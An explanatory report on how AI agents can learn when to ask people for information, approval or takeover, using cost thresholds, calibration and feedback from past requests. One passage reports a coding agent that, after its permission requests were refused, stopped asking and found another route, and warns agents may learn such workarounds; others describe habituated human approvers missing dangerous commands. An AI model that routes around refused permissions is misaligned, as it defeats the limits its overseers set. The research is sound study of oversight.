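# Training AI agents when to ask for help, using feedback on their past requests

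## What it means for an agent to escalate, and the two ways to get it wrong

An AI agent is a computer system, usually built around a large language model, that uses tools to act on someone's behalf. It can query a database, edit a file, send an email or move money. An agent escalates when it stops acting alone and asks a helper, which may be a person or a stronger AI system, for information, approval or a takeover. An agent that handles thousands of cases has to choose in each one whether to ask. Some of its requests turn out to be pointless, and in other cases it goes ahead alone when it should have asked. Developers can use the record of these choices to train the agent, or a smaller system that monitors it, to ask at better moments.

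A customer asks an online shop's AI support agent to refund a $180 pair of headphones that stopped working. The agent can look up the order, compare it with the returns policy and issue the payment. But the return window closed two days ago, and the customer writes that an employee promised an exception by phone. The agent can pay, refuse, or pass the case to an employee. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* names refund approval as work that suits agents, because it involves exceptions that fixed rules handle badly. It also lists large refunds among the actions that should trigger human oversight.

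Suppose a coding agent is building the shop's checkout page, and its instructions don't say whether a customer can combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) uses this question as an illustration. The agent can search the project's tests and issue history for an answer, ask the developer, or pick one reading and carry on. *CONTRA* (2026), a paper on clarifying questions in code generation, describes the last option as silently adopting one plausible interpretation. A wrong guess can go unnoticed because the code still works. The page loads and prices appear, but the shop may give away double discounts until someone checks the accounts.

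DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) point out in *Act or Escalate?* that whenever an agent calls a tool, responds or commits a change, it implicitly chooses to go ahead without asking for guidance.

### Three kinds of request

An agent asks for missing information when it lacks a fact or preference the task depends on. In the coupon example, the developer answers the agent's question, and the agent uses the answer to continue the task.

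In a request for approval, by contrast, the agent has already chosen an action and waits for permission to take it. In an example from *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* (2026), a dot, OpenAI's personal agent, finds that a television the user bought is now $300 cheaper, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves.

In a takeover, the helper does the work. Operator, an earlier OpenAI agent that used a web browser, asked for confirmation before it submitted an order, but asked the user to take over the browser for passwords and payment details, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Operator*. In customer service, a takeover means that an employee continues the conversation, while a coding agent hands control back to its user.

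Other papers use different categories. *HAS-Bench* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) groups approval and takeover under "control" and adds a category for feedback on unfinished work. *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents* (Zheng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) counts requests for clarification separately from escalation, since asking for a missing dose is very different from handing a patient to a clinician. Escalation rates from studies with such different definitions are not directly comparable.

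The agent has to learn a different prediction for each kind of request. Before asking for information, it needs to estimate whether the answer would change what it does; before asking for approval, how likely the helper is to refuse or amend the action; and before asking for a takeover, whether the helper would do the job better. The right helper can also depend on the kind of request. For example, a customer can supply an order number but cannot approve their own refund.

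In practice, agents escalate for a mix of reasons. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic had its model Claude classify 500,000 completed turns of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The agent's common reasons for stopping were to offer a choice between approaches (35% of cases), clarify a vague request (13%), obtain credentials or access (12%), and get approval (11%).

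### Four possible outcomes

Whether an escalation was worth making depends on a comparison between the outcome the agent would have reached alone and the outcome it reaches with help. Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents*, express the comparison as a yes-or-no variable, *g*. For tasks with a checkable answer, they set *g* = 1 only when the agent's own answer is wrong and the answer with help is right. Everything else gets *g* = 0. Combined with the agent's choice, this gives four cells:

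| | Help would materially improve the outcome (*g* = 1) | Help would not (*g* = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent escalates** | Needed escalation | Unneeded escalation |
| **Agent acts alone** | Missed escalation | Sound solo action |

Suppose an employee did promise the customer an exception, and the agent was about to refuse. If the agent asks a colleague, who finds the promise and pays, the escalation was needed. If it refuses without asking, that is a missed escalation. If the agent had instead planned to pay, but asked first and the colleague paid too, the escalation was unneeded, however unsure the agent was.

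An error by the agent does not by itself mean that it should have asked for help, because the helper can be wrong too. If the colleague had also overlooked the promise and refused, asking would have taken the colleague's time without helping the customer, so the case belongs in the right-hand column.

Organisations can also set rules for when an agent needs to escalate. Zheng and colleagues use a reference policy to specify which of their healthcare episodes require a handoff, and an agent that handles one of those episodes itself has missed an escalation. A shop might likewise require every refund above $500 to go to a manager. Under such rules, the agent has nothing to learn about when to ask, and a request that follows one can still be unneeded by the table's definition.

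### Precision, recall and the missed-escalation rate

Suppose the support agent handles 1,000 refund requests, and an unusually thorough audit establishes for each one whether help would have mattered:

| | Help would matter | Help would not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Escalated** | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| **Acted alone** | 20 | 860 | 880 |
| **Total** | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Three rates follow from these counts.

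- **Precision** is the share of escalations that were needed: 80 / 120, or 67%.
- **Recall** is the share of needed escalations that the agent made: 80 / 100, or 80%.
- The **missed-escalation rate** is the share of needed escalations that the agent failed to make: 20 / 100, or 20%. It always equals one minus recall.

How serious the agent's errors look depends on the denominator. The agent failed to ask for help in 20 of 1,000 requests, which is only 2% of the total but a fifth of the cases where asking would have made a difference to the customer. Its overall accuracy was 94%, but an agent that never asked for help would still score 90%. Its specificity, the share of cases not needing help that it rightly kept, was 860 / 900, or 96%, yet a third of the requests it sent to employees did not need their help.

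A long coding task may contain several gaps, so Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, count gaps and questions within tasks. Precision is the share of an agent's questions that target a real gap, and recall is the share of gaps that the questions resolve. They combine the two in a harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which stays low if either part is low. An agent that resolves four of five gaps by asking fifty questions has a recall of 80% and a precision of 8%, so its harmonic mean is 14.5%. The formula gives precision and recall equal weight, but a shop that loses far more from a wrong refund than from a minute of an employee's time has no reason to weight them equally.

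### Why neither extreme works

An agent that escalated all 1,000 refund requests would have perfect recall but only 10% precision, and it would save no labour, since an employee would still have to consider every case. Some bad refunds could still get through, because a reviewer who has approved hundreds of requests will probably approve the bad ones as well. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, warns in *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* that routing every action through human review produces rubber-stamp approvals. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026), a paper on when agents should execute, ask or refuse, connects this with older research on automation, in which large volumes of confirmation prompts led to alarm fatigue and excessive trust in the machine.

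Wang and colleagues note that a question the agent could have answered itself may also delay one that only the human can answer, and that one person may be overseeing several agents at once.

An agent that never asks has a missed-escalation rate of 100%, and its errors spread. An employee who misreads the returns policy gets some refunds wrong before a colleague notices, but an agent with the same misreading applies it to every matching request until someone checks. If an agent writes the wrong discount rule into software, other code comes to rely on it, and correcting the rule later means correcting that code too.

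### Score, threshold and calibration

To ask for help in some cases and not in others, the system needs a score for each case. *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, a page in the documentation of the machine-learning library scikit-learn, uses a weather example to separate estimating from deciding. Estimating the chance of rain is one problem, and deciding whether to take an umbrella is another. The estimate corresponds to the score, and the threshold is the score at which the decision changes.

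DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju have the agent estimate its chance of being right and escalate when that chance falls below the threshold. Kiyani and colleagues have it estimate the value of help, meaning the probability that help would materially improve this particular outcome, and escalate when that value rises above the threshold. These two scores can lead to different decisions. If the employee who supposedly promised the exception has left the company and kept no notes, the agent may well be wrong about the refund, but its human colleagues would be guessing too, so the value of help is low even though the chance of error is high.

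Moving the threshold trades one error for the other. The shop could lower its threshold on the value of help until the agent escalates 300 requests instead of 120. The agent might then catch 95 of the 100 that matter, but precision would drop to 32%. How far to lower the threshold depends on the cost ratio, which is the cost of a wrong action divided by the cost of one escalation. To reduce both errors at once, the shop needs a score that estimates the value of help more accurately.

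Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. The standard test, given in scikit-learn's *Probability calibration*, is that about 80% of cases with a score close to 0.8 should turn out positive. A threshold works as intended only if the scores are calibrated. Suppose the shop wants the agent to escalate whenever the probability that help would matter exceeds 10%, but the system assigns 5% to a group of cases in which help would matter 20% of the time. The agent will handle all of these cases alone.

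Besides being calibrated, a good score has to rank the cases by how likely help is to matter. A system that gave each of the 1,000 refund requests a score of 0.1 would be perfectly calibrated, because help matters in exactly 100 of them, but its scores would be useless for choosing which to escalate. Poor calibration is often easier to fix than poor ranking. If every score is half what it should be, the ranking is still correct, and halving the threshold restores the right decisions. However, someone has to discover the error first, which requires records of how earlier cases turned out.

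### The learning loop

Learning from past requests repeats a short sequence. Kiyani and colleagues set out a version in which the system updates itself as it works, and other methods collect many cases before they change anything. For the refund agent, one pass looks like this:

1. **Case.** A request arrives, and the agent works out what it would do alone. It would refuse.
2. **Score.** The system estimates the value of help at 0.12.
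3. **Decision.** The threshold is 0.10, so the agent escalates. Had the score been lower, it would have refused the refund itself.
4. **Outcome.** An employee finds a note of the promised exception and pays.
5. **Label.** The agent's plan was wrong and the helper's decision was right, so the system records a needed escalation.
6. **Update.** The system uses the label to adjust the score, the threshold or the language model itself, and the next request arrives.

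The threshold is a single number, so it can be updated after every labelled case. A score with many adjustable parts needs more examples, and retraining a language model usually requires a large batch.

The system gets a label only when the agent escalates. If the agent refuses the refund alone, no employee looks for the note, and nothing in the record shows that help would have mattered. The threshold therefore controls which labels the system receives. If it is too high, the agent rarely asks, and few cases reveal the mistake. Kiyani and colleagues address this through exploration, in which the agent escalates a small random share of the cases it would otherwise have handled alone and learns from them whether it should have been asking.

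## How the costs of the two errors set the threshold

The refund agent's threshold of 0.10 on the value of help implies that a wrong decision costs ten times as much as a request for help. The shop can also start from the two costs and work out the threshold.

### Deriving the rule

Let c_l be the cost of one escalation, c_w the cost of a wrong action, and p the agent's chance of being right. Assume for now that the helper is always right and that a correct action costs nothing. Escalating then costs c_l whatever happens, while acting alone costs c_w with probability 1 − p. The agent should act alone when

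(1 − p) × c_w ≤ c_l, or equivalently p ≥ 1 − c_l/c_w.

Suppose an employee's time on one request costs the shop $4, and a wrong refund decision costs $100. The threshold is 1 − 4/100 = 0.96. An agent that is 95% sure expects to lose $5 by acting and $4 by asking, so it should ask. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the error's cost to the cost of asking. A ratio of 2 gives a threshold of 0.50, a ratio of 10 gives 0.90, and a ratio of 100 gives 0.99. If asking costs more than the error it might prevent, the agent should never ask. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that, for an agent with calibrated confidence, every other threshold has a higher expected cost.

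C. K. Chow studied this kind of choice in 1957 for machines that read magnetic-ink characters on checks. Chow let the machine reject a character it could not read reliably. Each outcome had a cost, lowest for a correct reading, higher for a rejection and highest for a misreading, and the machine chose the option with the lowest expected cost. Chow's 1970 sequel (reprinted with the first paper in Agrawala 1977, *Machine Recognition of Patterns*) gives a simpler rule, which is to reject whenever the probability of error exceeds a fixed threshold *t*. Setting *t* to c_l/c_w gives the agent's rule. Mao (2025), in *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral*, credits Chow's two papers with starting research on confidence-based abstention.

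### Elkan's four costs

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gave a formula for any choice between two options when there are two possible states of the world. It takes one cost for each of the four combinations. For the refund agent they are:

| | Help would matter | Help would not |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent escalates** | $4 | $4 |
| **Agent acts alone** | $100 | $0 |

In these terms, the agent should escalate when the probability that help would matter is at least

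(unneeded − solo) / (unneeded − solo + missed − needed),

where each word stands for the cost of that outcome. The result is 4 / (4 + 96) = 0.04. With a perfect helper, help matters exactly when the agent is wrong, so this is the same rule as a confidence threshold of 0.96.

A common short version of the formula, unneeded / (unneeded + missed), sets the cost of both correct decisions to zero. Here it gives 4/104, or 0.038, instead of 0.04, because it leaves out the $4 cost of a needed escalation. The difference is tiny in this case, but when a missed escalation costs only twice as much as an unneeded one, the short version gives 0.33 instead of 0.50. The shop can still use the short version if it counts a missed escalation as $96, the loss beyond the $4 it would have spent anyway.

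Elkan found a similar accounting mistake in a well-known dataset of German loan applicants. Its cost table assigns 5 to lending to someone who defaults, 1 to turning away a good customer and 0 to turning away a bad one. But a bank that denies a loan has the same cash whether the customer was good or bad, so the two entries for denial should be equal. Elkan recommends measuring every gain and loss from the position just before the decision.

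### When the helper can be wrong

Suppose the helper errs at rate h, and each error also costs c_w. Asking then has an expected cost of c_l + h × c_w, and the agent's threshold becomes 1 − c_l/c_w − h. A helper who errs 3% of the time lowers the threshold from 0.96 to 0.93. An agent that is 94% sure expects to lose $6 by acting alone and $7 by asking, so it should act.

A single average for h can be misleading, because requests that are hard for the agent may also be hard for employees. The table below uses invented probabilities and the same costs of $4 and $100.

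| Request | Agent right | Helper right | Expected cost alone | Expected cost of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed promise, notes on file | 60% | 97% | $40 | $7 |
| Claimed promise, no notes and the employee has left | 60% | 62% | $40 | $42 |
| Unusual customs charge | 90% | 97% | $10 | $7 |
| Routine return | 99% | 99% | $1 | $5 |

The agent should ask about the customs charge, even though it is 90% sure, and decide the second request alone, even though it is only 60% sure. Low confidence is therefore not in itself a reason to ask. In general, the agent should escalate when the helper's chance of being right exceeds the agent's by more than c_l/c_w. Kiyani and colleagues accordingly treat uncertainty as a property of the agent and the helper together.

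Olaya, Verbeke and colleagues (2021), in *To do or not to do*, apply the same reasoning to business decisions such as which customers should get a discount. The decision depends on how much the discount changes a customer's chance of buying. Marketers call customers who would buy anyway "sure things" and those who would never buy "lost causes", and a discount is wasted on both. For an agent, the sure things are requests it would get right alone, and the lost causes are those the helper would also get wrong.

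A helper can also replace an agent's right answer with a wrong one, much as a marketing campaign can drive away the customers marketers call "do-not-disturbs". The helper's advantage in accuracy is the chance that it corrects the agent minus the chance that it spoils a right answer. The value of help, as Kiyani and colleagues define it for tasks with checkable answers, counts only the corrections. If helpers rarely spoil right answers, the agent can escalate when the value of help exceeds c_l/c_w. If the reviewer is hurried, or the helper is an AI not much better than the agent, the shop needs to subtract the chance of a spoiled answer before making that comparison.

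### What biased confidence costs

If an agent overstates its chance of being right by m, it starts acting alone when its true chance is only 0.96 − m. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that expected cost rises with the size of this bias, whether the agent overstates or understates its chance.

If the helper is perfect and the agent's true chance of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the bias adds an average loss of c_w × m²/2 per task. The bias changes the decision only when the true chance is between 0.96 − m and 0.96, which is a share m of all cases. Acting alone costs the same as asking at the top of that range and m × c_w more at the bottom, so the average excess within it is m × c_w/2. With m = 0.1 and c_w = $100, the loss is $0.50 per task, and doubling the bias would quadruple it.

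With this spread of cases, a calibrated agent costs the shop $3.92 per task, one that always asks costs $4.00, and the overconfident agent costs $4.42. The shop would therefore do better to have the overconfident agent ask every time. An agent that understates its chances by 0.1 never reaches a stated confidence of 0.96, so it always asks, which costs only $0.08 more than perfect calibration. (The formula no longer applies here, because the shifted threshold is above 1.) When errors are expensive, overconfidence is the more costly bias. The $0.50 loss from overconfidence also depends on how many cases lie near the threshold. If five times as many fell in the affected band, the loss would be $2.50 per task.

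Developers can correct a constant bias by moving the threshold by the same amount. When the errors are less regular, they have to tune the threshold on data instead of calculating it from the costs, as *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) points out. Elkan gives the same advice for naive Bayes classifiers, simple statistical models whose probabilities tend to be too close to 0 or 1 but usually rank cases correctly.

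An agent whose bias differs between kinds of case needs more than one threshold. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probability estimates contain errors, and it proposes a separate threshold for each class. If the refund agent is overconfident only about foreign orders, the shop could make it ask more readily about those and keep the same threshold for the rest.

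### Capping missed escalations instead

Some organisations would rather state how many missed escalations they can tolerate than put a number on the harm each one does. Kiyani and colleagues minimise the number of requests while keeping the missed-escalation rate below a cap. They prove that the best policy is again to ask when the value of help exceeds a threshold.

The reason is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose the shop's 1,000 refund requests fall into four groups:

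| Group | Requests | Value of help | Needed escalations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 0.75 | 60 |
| B | 120 | 0.20 | 24 |
| C | 200 | 0.05 | 10 |
| D | 600 | 0.01 | 6 |

With a cap of 20%, the agent has to catch 80 of the 100 needed escalations, and it makes the fewest requests by starting with the highest scores. Group A supplies 60, and asking about 100 of the 120 requests in group B supplies the other 20. The total is 180 requests, and the threshold is 0.20. Replacing any of these with a request from group C would catch fewer needed escalations. Since the requests in group B all have the same score, the agent has to choose among them at random, which the theorem allows.

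The cost rule also gives a threshold of 0.20 when an error costs five times as much as a request. The two approaches therefore lead to the same decisions, and every cap implies a cost ratio that the shop can check against its actual costs. If a request costs $4, the shop has in effect valued a missed escalation at $20 by choosing a cap of 20%. If a missed escalation really costs $100, the threshold should be 0.04, and the agent should ask about groups A, B and C, making 400 requests and missing only 6% of needed escalations.

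The approaches diverge when the mix of cases changes. Suppose the shop clarifies its returns policy, and the value of help falls to a tenth of its former level in every group. The agent would still need to ask for help 180 times to meet the 20% cap, because the cap applies to the share of needed escalations, not their number. The cost rule, with its threshold still at 0.04, would have the agent ask for help only with the 80 requests in group A. A cap suits an organisation that has promised a certain level of reliability, while stated costs make better use of employees' time. Kiyani and colleagues also provide an algorithm that adjusts the threshold as cases arrive to stay within the cap.

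### Limited reviewer time

If the shop has only enough employees to answer 150 requests instead of 400, the agent should again start at the top, with all of group A and 70 requests from group B. Chow's 1957 paper includes a version of this problem, in which the machine must minimize its error rate for a given rate of rejection.

The shortage raises the effective cost of each request. One more request from group B would prevent an expected loss of 0.20 × $100 = $20 and take $4 of an employee's time, so an extra slot in the queue is worth $16 to the shop, which economists call its shadow price. The shop gets the right decisions by charging the agent $20 for each request instead of $4, which raises the threshold from 0.04 to 0.20. The shop can also use the shadow price to decide whether to hire. Once employees can handle 200 requests, the next request comes from group C and prevents an expected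 loss of only $5, so the shadow price drops to $1. Beyond 400 requests it is zero, because asking about group D costs more than it saves. The cost of an interruption also depends on what the helper is doing at the time.

Limited capacity can change which scoring model is best. *Adaptive Learning for the Resource-Constrained Classification Problem* (Shifman Abukasis, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a hospital that has 100 COVID-19 test kits for 1,000 people, 100 of whom are infected. Missing an infected person costs $19, and flagging a healthy one costs $1. The first model flags the 200 people with a high fever, 80 of whom are infected. With unlimited kits, its errors would cost $500. But it gives all 200 the same score, so the hospital has to pick half of them at random, and the cost rises to $1,200. A second model flags only 80 people, 60 of whom are infected, and its errors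 cost $780. It would be worse than the first if kits were unlimited, but it is better at identifying the most likely cases. To train such a model, the researchers repeatedly adjust the error costs until the number of people flagged fits the supply.

### Where the costs come from

The organisation that deploys the agent usually states the costs. The cost of an escalation includes the helper's time and the customer's wait. The cost of an error depends heavily on whether anyone can undo it. If an escalation costs $4 and the shop cannot recover a $180 refund paid by mistake, the agent should ask whenever its chance of error exceeds 4/180, or about 2%. A mistaken refusal might cost only $12 to put right when the customer complains, so the agent should ask only when its chance of error exceeds 4/12, or about 33%. That 33% threshold is too high, though, if many customers give up without complaining.

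Elkan uses credit card payments to show how costs can vary from case to case. Refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 to the bank, and refusing a legitimate one costs it $20. Approving a legitimate payment earns 2% of the amount, and approving a fraudulent one loses all of it. The bank should therefore refuse a $100 payment when the chance of fraud exceeds 15%, but a $5,000 payment when it exceeds about 2%. Sometimes the cost of an error is unknown when the agent has to decide. *How to deal with the case when one class is rare?* (Elkan, 2001) describes joint work with Zadrozny on such problems, in which a system has to learn to estimate both the costs and the probabilities.

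Costs can also be inferred from people's past decisions. Suppose the shop has records of when its employees consulted a manager, together with an estimate for each case of the probability that the manager's input would matter. If employees consulted the manager above 4% and decided alone below it, they were behaving as if an error cost 25 times as much as a consultation. This approach is called inverse decision theory, and Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, work out how many decisions it needs. To locate the threshold within a margin ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to observe

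ln(2/δ) / (d × ε)

decisions, where d is roughly the density of cases near the threshold. For a margin of 0.02 and 95% confidence, that is 185 decisions if the cases are spread evenly over all probabilities, and 923 if they are a fifth as dense near the threshold. Even then, a threshold of 0.04 ± 0.02 leaves the cost ratio anywhere between 17 and 50.

People who weigh the two errors differently make different decisions only in uncertain cases, so clear-cut cases don't show how someone weighs them, however many there are. For example, no government would quarantine a traveller whom a perfectly accurate test has shown to be healthy, so letting that traveller go doesn't show how a government weighs freedom of movement against public health.

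The method can tolerate some poor decision-making. Laidlaw and Russell consider an emergency doctor who uses only blood pressure and heart rate to decide whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. If the observer knows which facts the doctor uses, the method needs no extra decisions. If not, the number needed roughly quadruples each time the desired margin of error is halved.

Two of their assumptions are demanding: that the observer knows the true probabilities, and that people try to minimise expected cost. The method also infers the costs to the people deciding, which may differ from the costs to their employer. An employee who is blamed for bad refunds but never for wasting a manager's time will consult the manager too often, and an agent trained on those decisions would do the same. Laidlaw and Russell also warn that systems that learn from human decisions could reproduce racism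 and sexism. Their method offers a partial check, since an observer can estimate the threshold separately for different groups, such as patients with and without insurance.

### When nobody knows the costs

The shop can only guess what a wrong refund costs, but it can calculate how much a bad guess matters. Take the four groups above, and suppose the true costs are $4 and $100. The last column shows the total cost of all requests and missed escalations.

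| Shop's guess at the cost of an error | Threshold on value of help | Requests | Missed escalations | True total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 0.40 | 80 | 40 | $4,320 |
| $50 | 0.08 | 200 | 16 | $2,400 |
| $100 | 0.04 | 400 | 6 | $2,200 |
| $200 | 0.02 | 400 | 6 | $2,200 |
| $1,000 | 0.004 | 1,000 | 0 | $4,000 |

Guessing half the true cost ratio adds 9% to the total cost, and guessing double adds nothing. The total nearly doubles if the guess is below a fifth of the true ratio or above four times it. Any ratio between 20 and 100 leads to the same decisions, so managers who disagree about the exact ratio may not need to settle on one. Drummond and Holte (2006) note that researchers in cost-sensitive learning evaluate classifiers under a range of cost matrices, and a shop can compare scoring models the same way.

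Every threshold implies a cost, even if nobody names one. Elkan observes that standard learning algorithms aim for accuracy and so implicitly use a threshold of 0.5. For the refund agent, that threshold would mean a wrong decision costs only twice as much as a question.

The objection is much stronger for rare and irreversible actions, such as deleting the only copy of the shop's customer records. If plausible cost ratios run from 10 to 10,000, the threshold could be anywhere from 10% down to 0.01%. The shop will also never have enough examples to check whether a score of 0.01% is calibrated. For such actions, a rule that the agent must always get approval is easier to defend than a calculated threshold.

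## What past requests for help reveal, and what they hide

To choose a threshold, the shop needs to know how often help matters, which it has to work out from records of earlier cases. A complete record contains what the agent would have done alone, what the helper decided, and how the case turned out. Most records contain only a click on "approve", a question nobody answered, or an angry email two weeks later. The table lists the common signals and the outcome each one supports.

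| Signal | Outcome it supports | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Helper approves the action | Unneeded escalation | The helper may approve by habit, or without understanding the action |
| Helper refuses or amends the action | Needed escalation | The helper may be wrong, or may object to one step and not to the plan |
| Answer changes the agent's plan | Needed escalation | The change may be trivial, or for the worse |
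| Answer leaves the plan unchanged | Unneeded escalation | The agent may have misread the answer |
| Nobody answers the question | None | The helper may be busy, or may find the question pointless |
| User interrupts the agent | Missed escalation | The user may be impatient, or may have what they need |
| User rolls the work back | Missed escalation | The user may have changed their mind |
| Customer makes contact again | Missed escalation | The customer may have a new question |
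| Customer complains later | Missed escalation | The customer may dislike a correct decision |

The shop gets no signal confirming the fourth outcome, in which the agent acts correctly without asking for help. It can only infer this outcome from the absence of trouble, which is weak evidence because customers who receive money by mistake rarely complain.

### Why an approved request may still be a needed one

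Suppose the agent is about to refuse a refund but first asks an employee whether to make an exception, and the employee approves it. The escalation was needed, but the record shows only an approval. To label such cases correctly, the shop needs the agent to record, before sending the request, what it would have done alone.

As a shortcut for reliable helpers, Kiyani and colleagues suggest counting help as having mattered whenever the agent's output changed. If the helper often makes mistakes, this also counts cases where the helper turned a right answer into a wrong one.

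Refusals can be ambiguous too. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 about permission requests from coding agents. After one interviewee refused several requests, the agent stopped asking and continued another way. The interviewee could not tell whether the new approach respected the limits they had tried to set. A developer who refuses to let an agent read a password file may be objecting to that one command, or to any solution that uses the password. If the record doesn't distinguish the two, an agent trained on it may learn to look for a workaround when it should ask about the approach.

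### Approval by habit

Salerno and colleagues warn developers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" once the requests became familiar. Another often approved requests without much thought when in a rush.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a 97% approval rate for permission prompts and describes an experiment on how closely people read them. Each of 1,053 paid testers saw a prompt for a clearly dangerous command partway through a coding session, and only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the prompt appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more others. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than most developers, and Anthropic was arguing for replacing the prompts with an automated check.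 Still, the decline within sessions is hard to explain without habit or fatigue.

Reviewers who approve decisions out of habit can badly distort the labels. Suppose 100 of the agent's 1,000 proposed refund decisions are wrong. A reviewer who catches all of them produces 100 labels of "needed", so the average value of help is 10%. A reviewer who catches 13.6% of them produces about 14 such labels, and the average falls to 1.4%. If the agent asks only when the value of help is above 4%, training it on the second reviewer's decisions would make it stop asking. In a narrow sense it would be right, since asking this reviewer seldom improves anything, but the shop would still be paying out on the 86 bad decisions the reviewer missed. The shop can detect the problem by planting a few decisions it knows are wrong and counting how many the reviewer catches.

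Habit can also build up over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code submitted by AI agents. Between the first and last tenth of a reviewer's experience, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, while comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut back most on comments. Better code could explain some of this, since the agents received updates during the period and the researchers did not measure code quality directly.

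Even an attentive person can judge a request only by the information available. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), participants approved 55% of unsafe requests when they saw a conventional prompt and 24% when they saw the fullest information about the action's consequences. With the fullest information, they also approved slightly fewer legitimate requests, 86% instead of 92%. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) attributes 31 of 290 incident reports to prompts that displayed a command without its effects. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. An approval given on so little information is poor evidence that the agent could have gone ahead without asking.

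### Interruptions, rollbacks and complaints

When the agent doesn't ask, the user may step in anyway. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from developers who had agreed to share them. Claude Code asked for clarification in about 3% of turns. Users interrupted it in 4.5% of turns and pushed back after about 46%, by correcting it, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. Training an agent only on its own requests therefore ignores most of the available evidence about when it needed help.

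However, many interruptions have nothing to do with the agent failing to ask for help. In Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, Claude classified 500,000 interruptions. In 32% of them, the user supplied missing technical context or corrections. In another 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, in 7% the user already had enough help, in 7% the user wanted to take the next step personally, and in 5% the requirements had changed. The interruption rate also depends on how people supervise. New users interrupted in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%, probably because experienced users more often let the agent run and watched it instead of approving each action. If training treated every interruption as the agent's mistake, the agent would wrongly be scored as performing worse for experienced users.

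Datasets that label user messages were often built for other purposes, and their categories don't exactly match missed escalations. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) counts a message as pushback if the user rejects the agent's work, interrupts the agent, or changes direction because of the work. It excludes messages that add information the agent could not have had. This exclusion makes sense for measuring dissatisfaction, but the added information may be exactly what the agent should have asked for. If a developer says afterward that coupons and loyalty discounts must never combine, the agent missed a chance to ask a useful question, even if the developer says it politely.

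One way to handle ambiguous signals is to give them less weight. *SWE-Together* (2026), a benchmark that uses simulated users, gives full weight to explicit corrections, in which the user says that the agent failed, and less to nudges. A shop could similarly count a complaint as one missed escalation if an employee has upheld it, and count an unexplained repeat contact as a fraction of one.

How much rollbacks reveal depends on how carefully users check the agent's work. Baumann and colleagues found that 59% of the code agents produced remained in the version users saved. The figure was 65% when the agent wrote nearly everything and 56% when user and agent wrote the code together. The higher rate might reflect better work by agents left alone or, as the researchers point out, less scrutiny from users. Their security scan gives a reason for caution, since sessions with almost no human code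 introduced about three times as many vulnerabilities per thousand lines as the shared ones.

### One-sided feedback

Complaints and rollbacks reveal some cases where the agent should have asked for help, but the shop still gets no label for most cases the agent handles alone. This is one-sided feedback, which arrives after only one of the two choices, in this case asking for help.

Helmbold, Littlestone and Long studied this problem in the 1990s under the name apple tasting. In *Apple Tasting Revisited*, Grant and Leslie (2021) describe a worker in a packing plant who judges apples by their appearance and can taste any that look suspicious. Tasting reveals whether an apple is bad, but a tasted apple can't be sold. A worker who never tastes the good-looking apples never learns which of them are rotten. For the agent, tasting an apple means escalating a case, and a rotten apple is a case where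 help matters. Grant and Leslie also give the example of credit card fraud, where a company gets immediate information only about the transactions it investigates.

Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023), in *Apple Tasting*, state the original bound on what one-sided feedback costs. Take a learning method that, if it saw the label of every case, would make at most M₊ unneeded escalations and M₋ missed ones. Helmbold, Littlestone and Long convert it into a method that sees labels only for escalated cases and makes, on average, at most

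M₊ + 2√(T × M₋)

mistakes over T cases. If M₊ and M₋ are both 10 and there are 10,000 cases, the limit rises from 20 mistakes to 642. The bound assumes that one of the rules the method considers is always right. Raman and colleagues prove that when labels are noisy, the number of mistakes beyond those of the best rule still grows roughly with √T, provided the set of rules is not too rich. The average cost per case therefore shrinks as the agent handles more of them.

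Researchers who study courts, lending and hiring call a similar gap the selective labels problem. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) defines it for decisions such as bail, where the outcome is visible only if the judge releases the defendant. A bank, too, learns whether an applicant would repay only if it makes the loan. The judge and the bank have to take a risk to get the label, while an agent gets it by asking for help, which is the cautious option. The agent can therefore collect missing labels without exposing customers to more of its own errors. Child-protection hotlines, the example in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021), also get labels from the cautious option, because the outcome is visible only if a worker decides that a call deserves a closer look.

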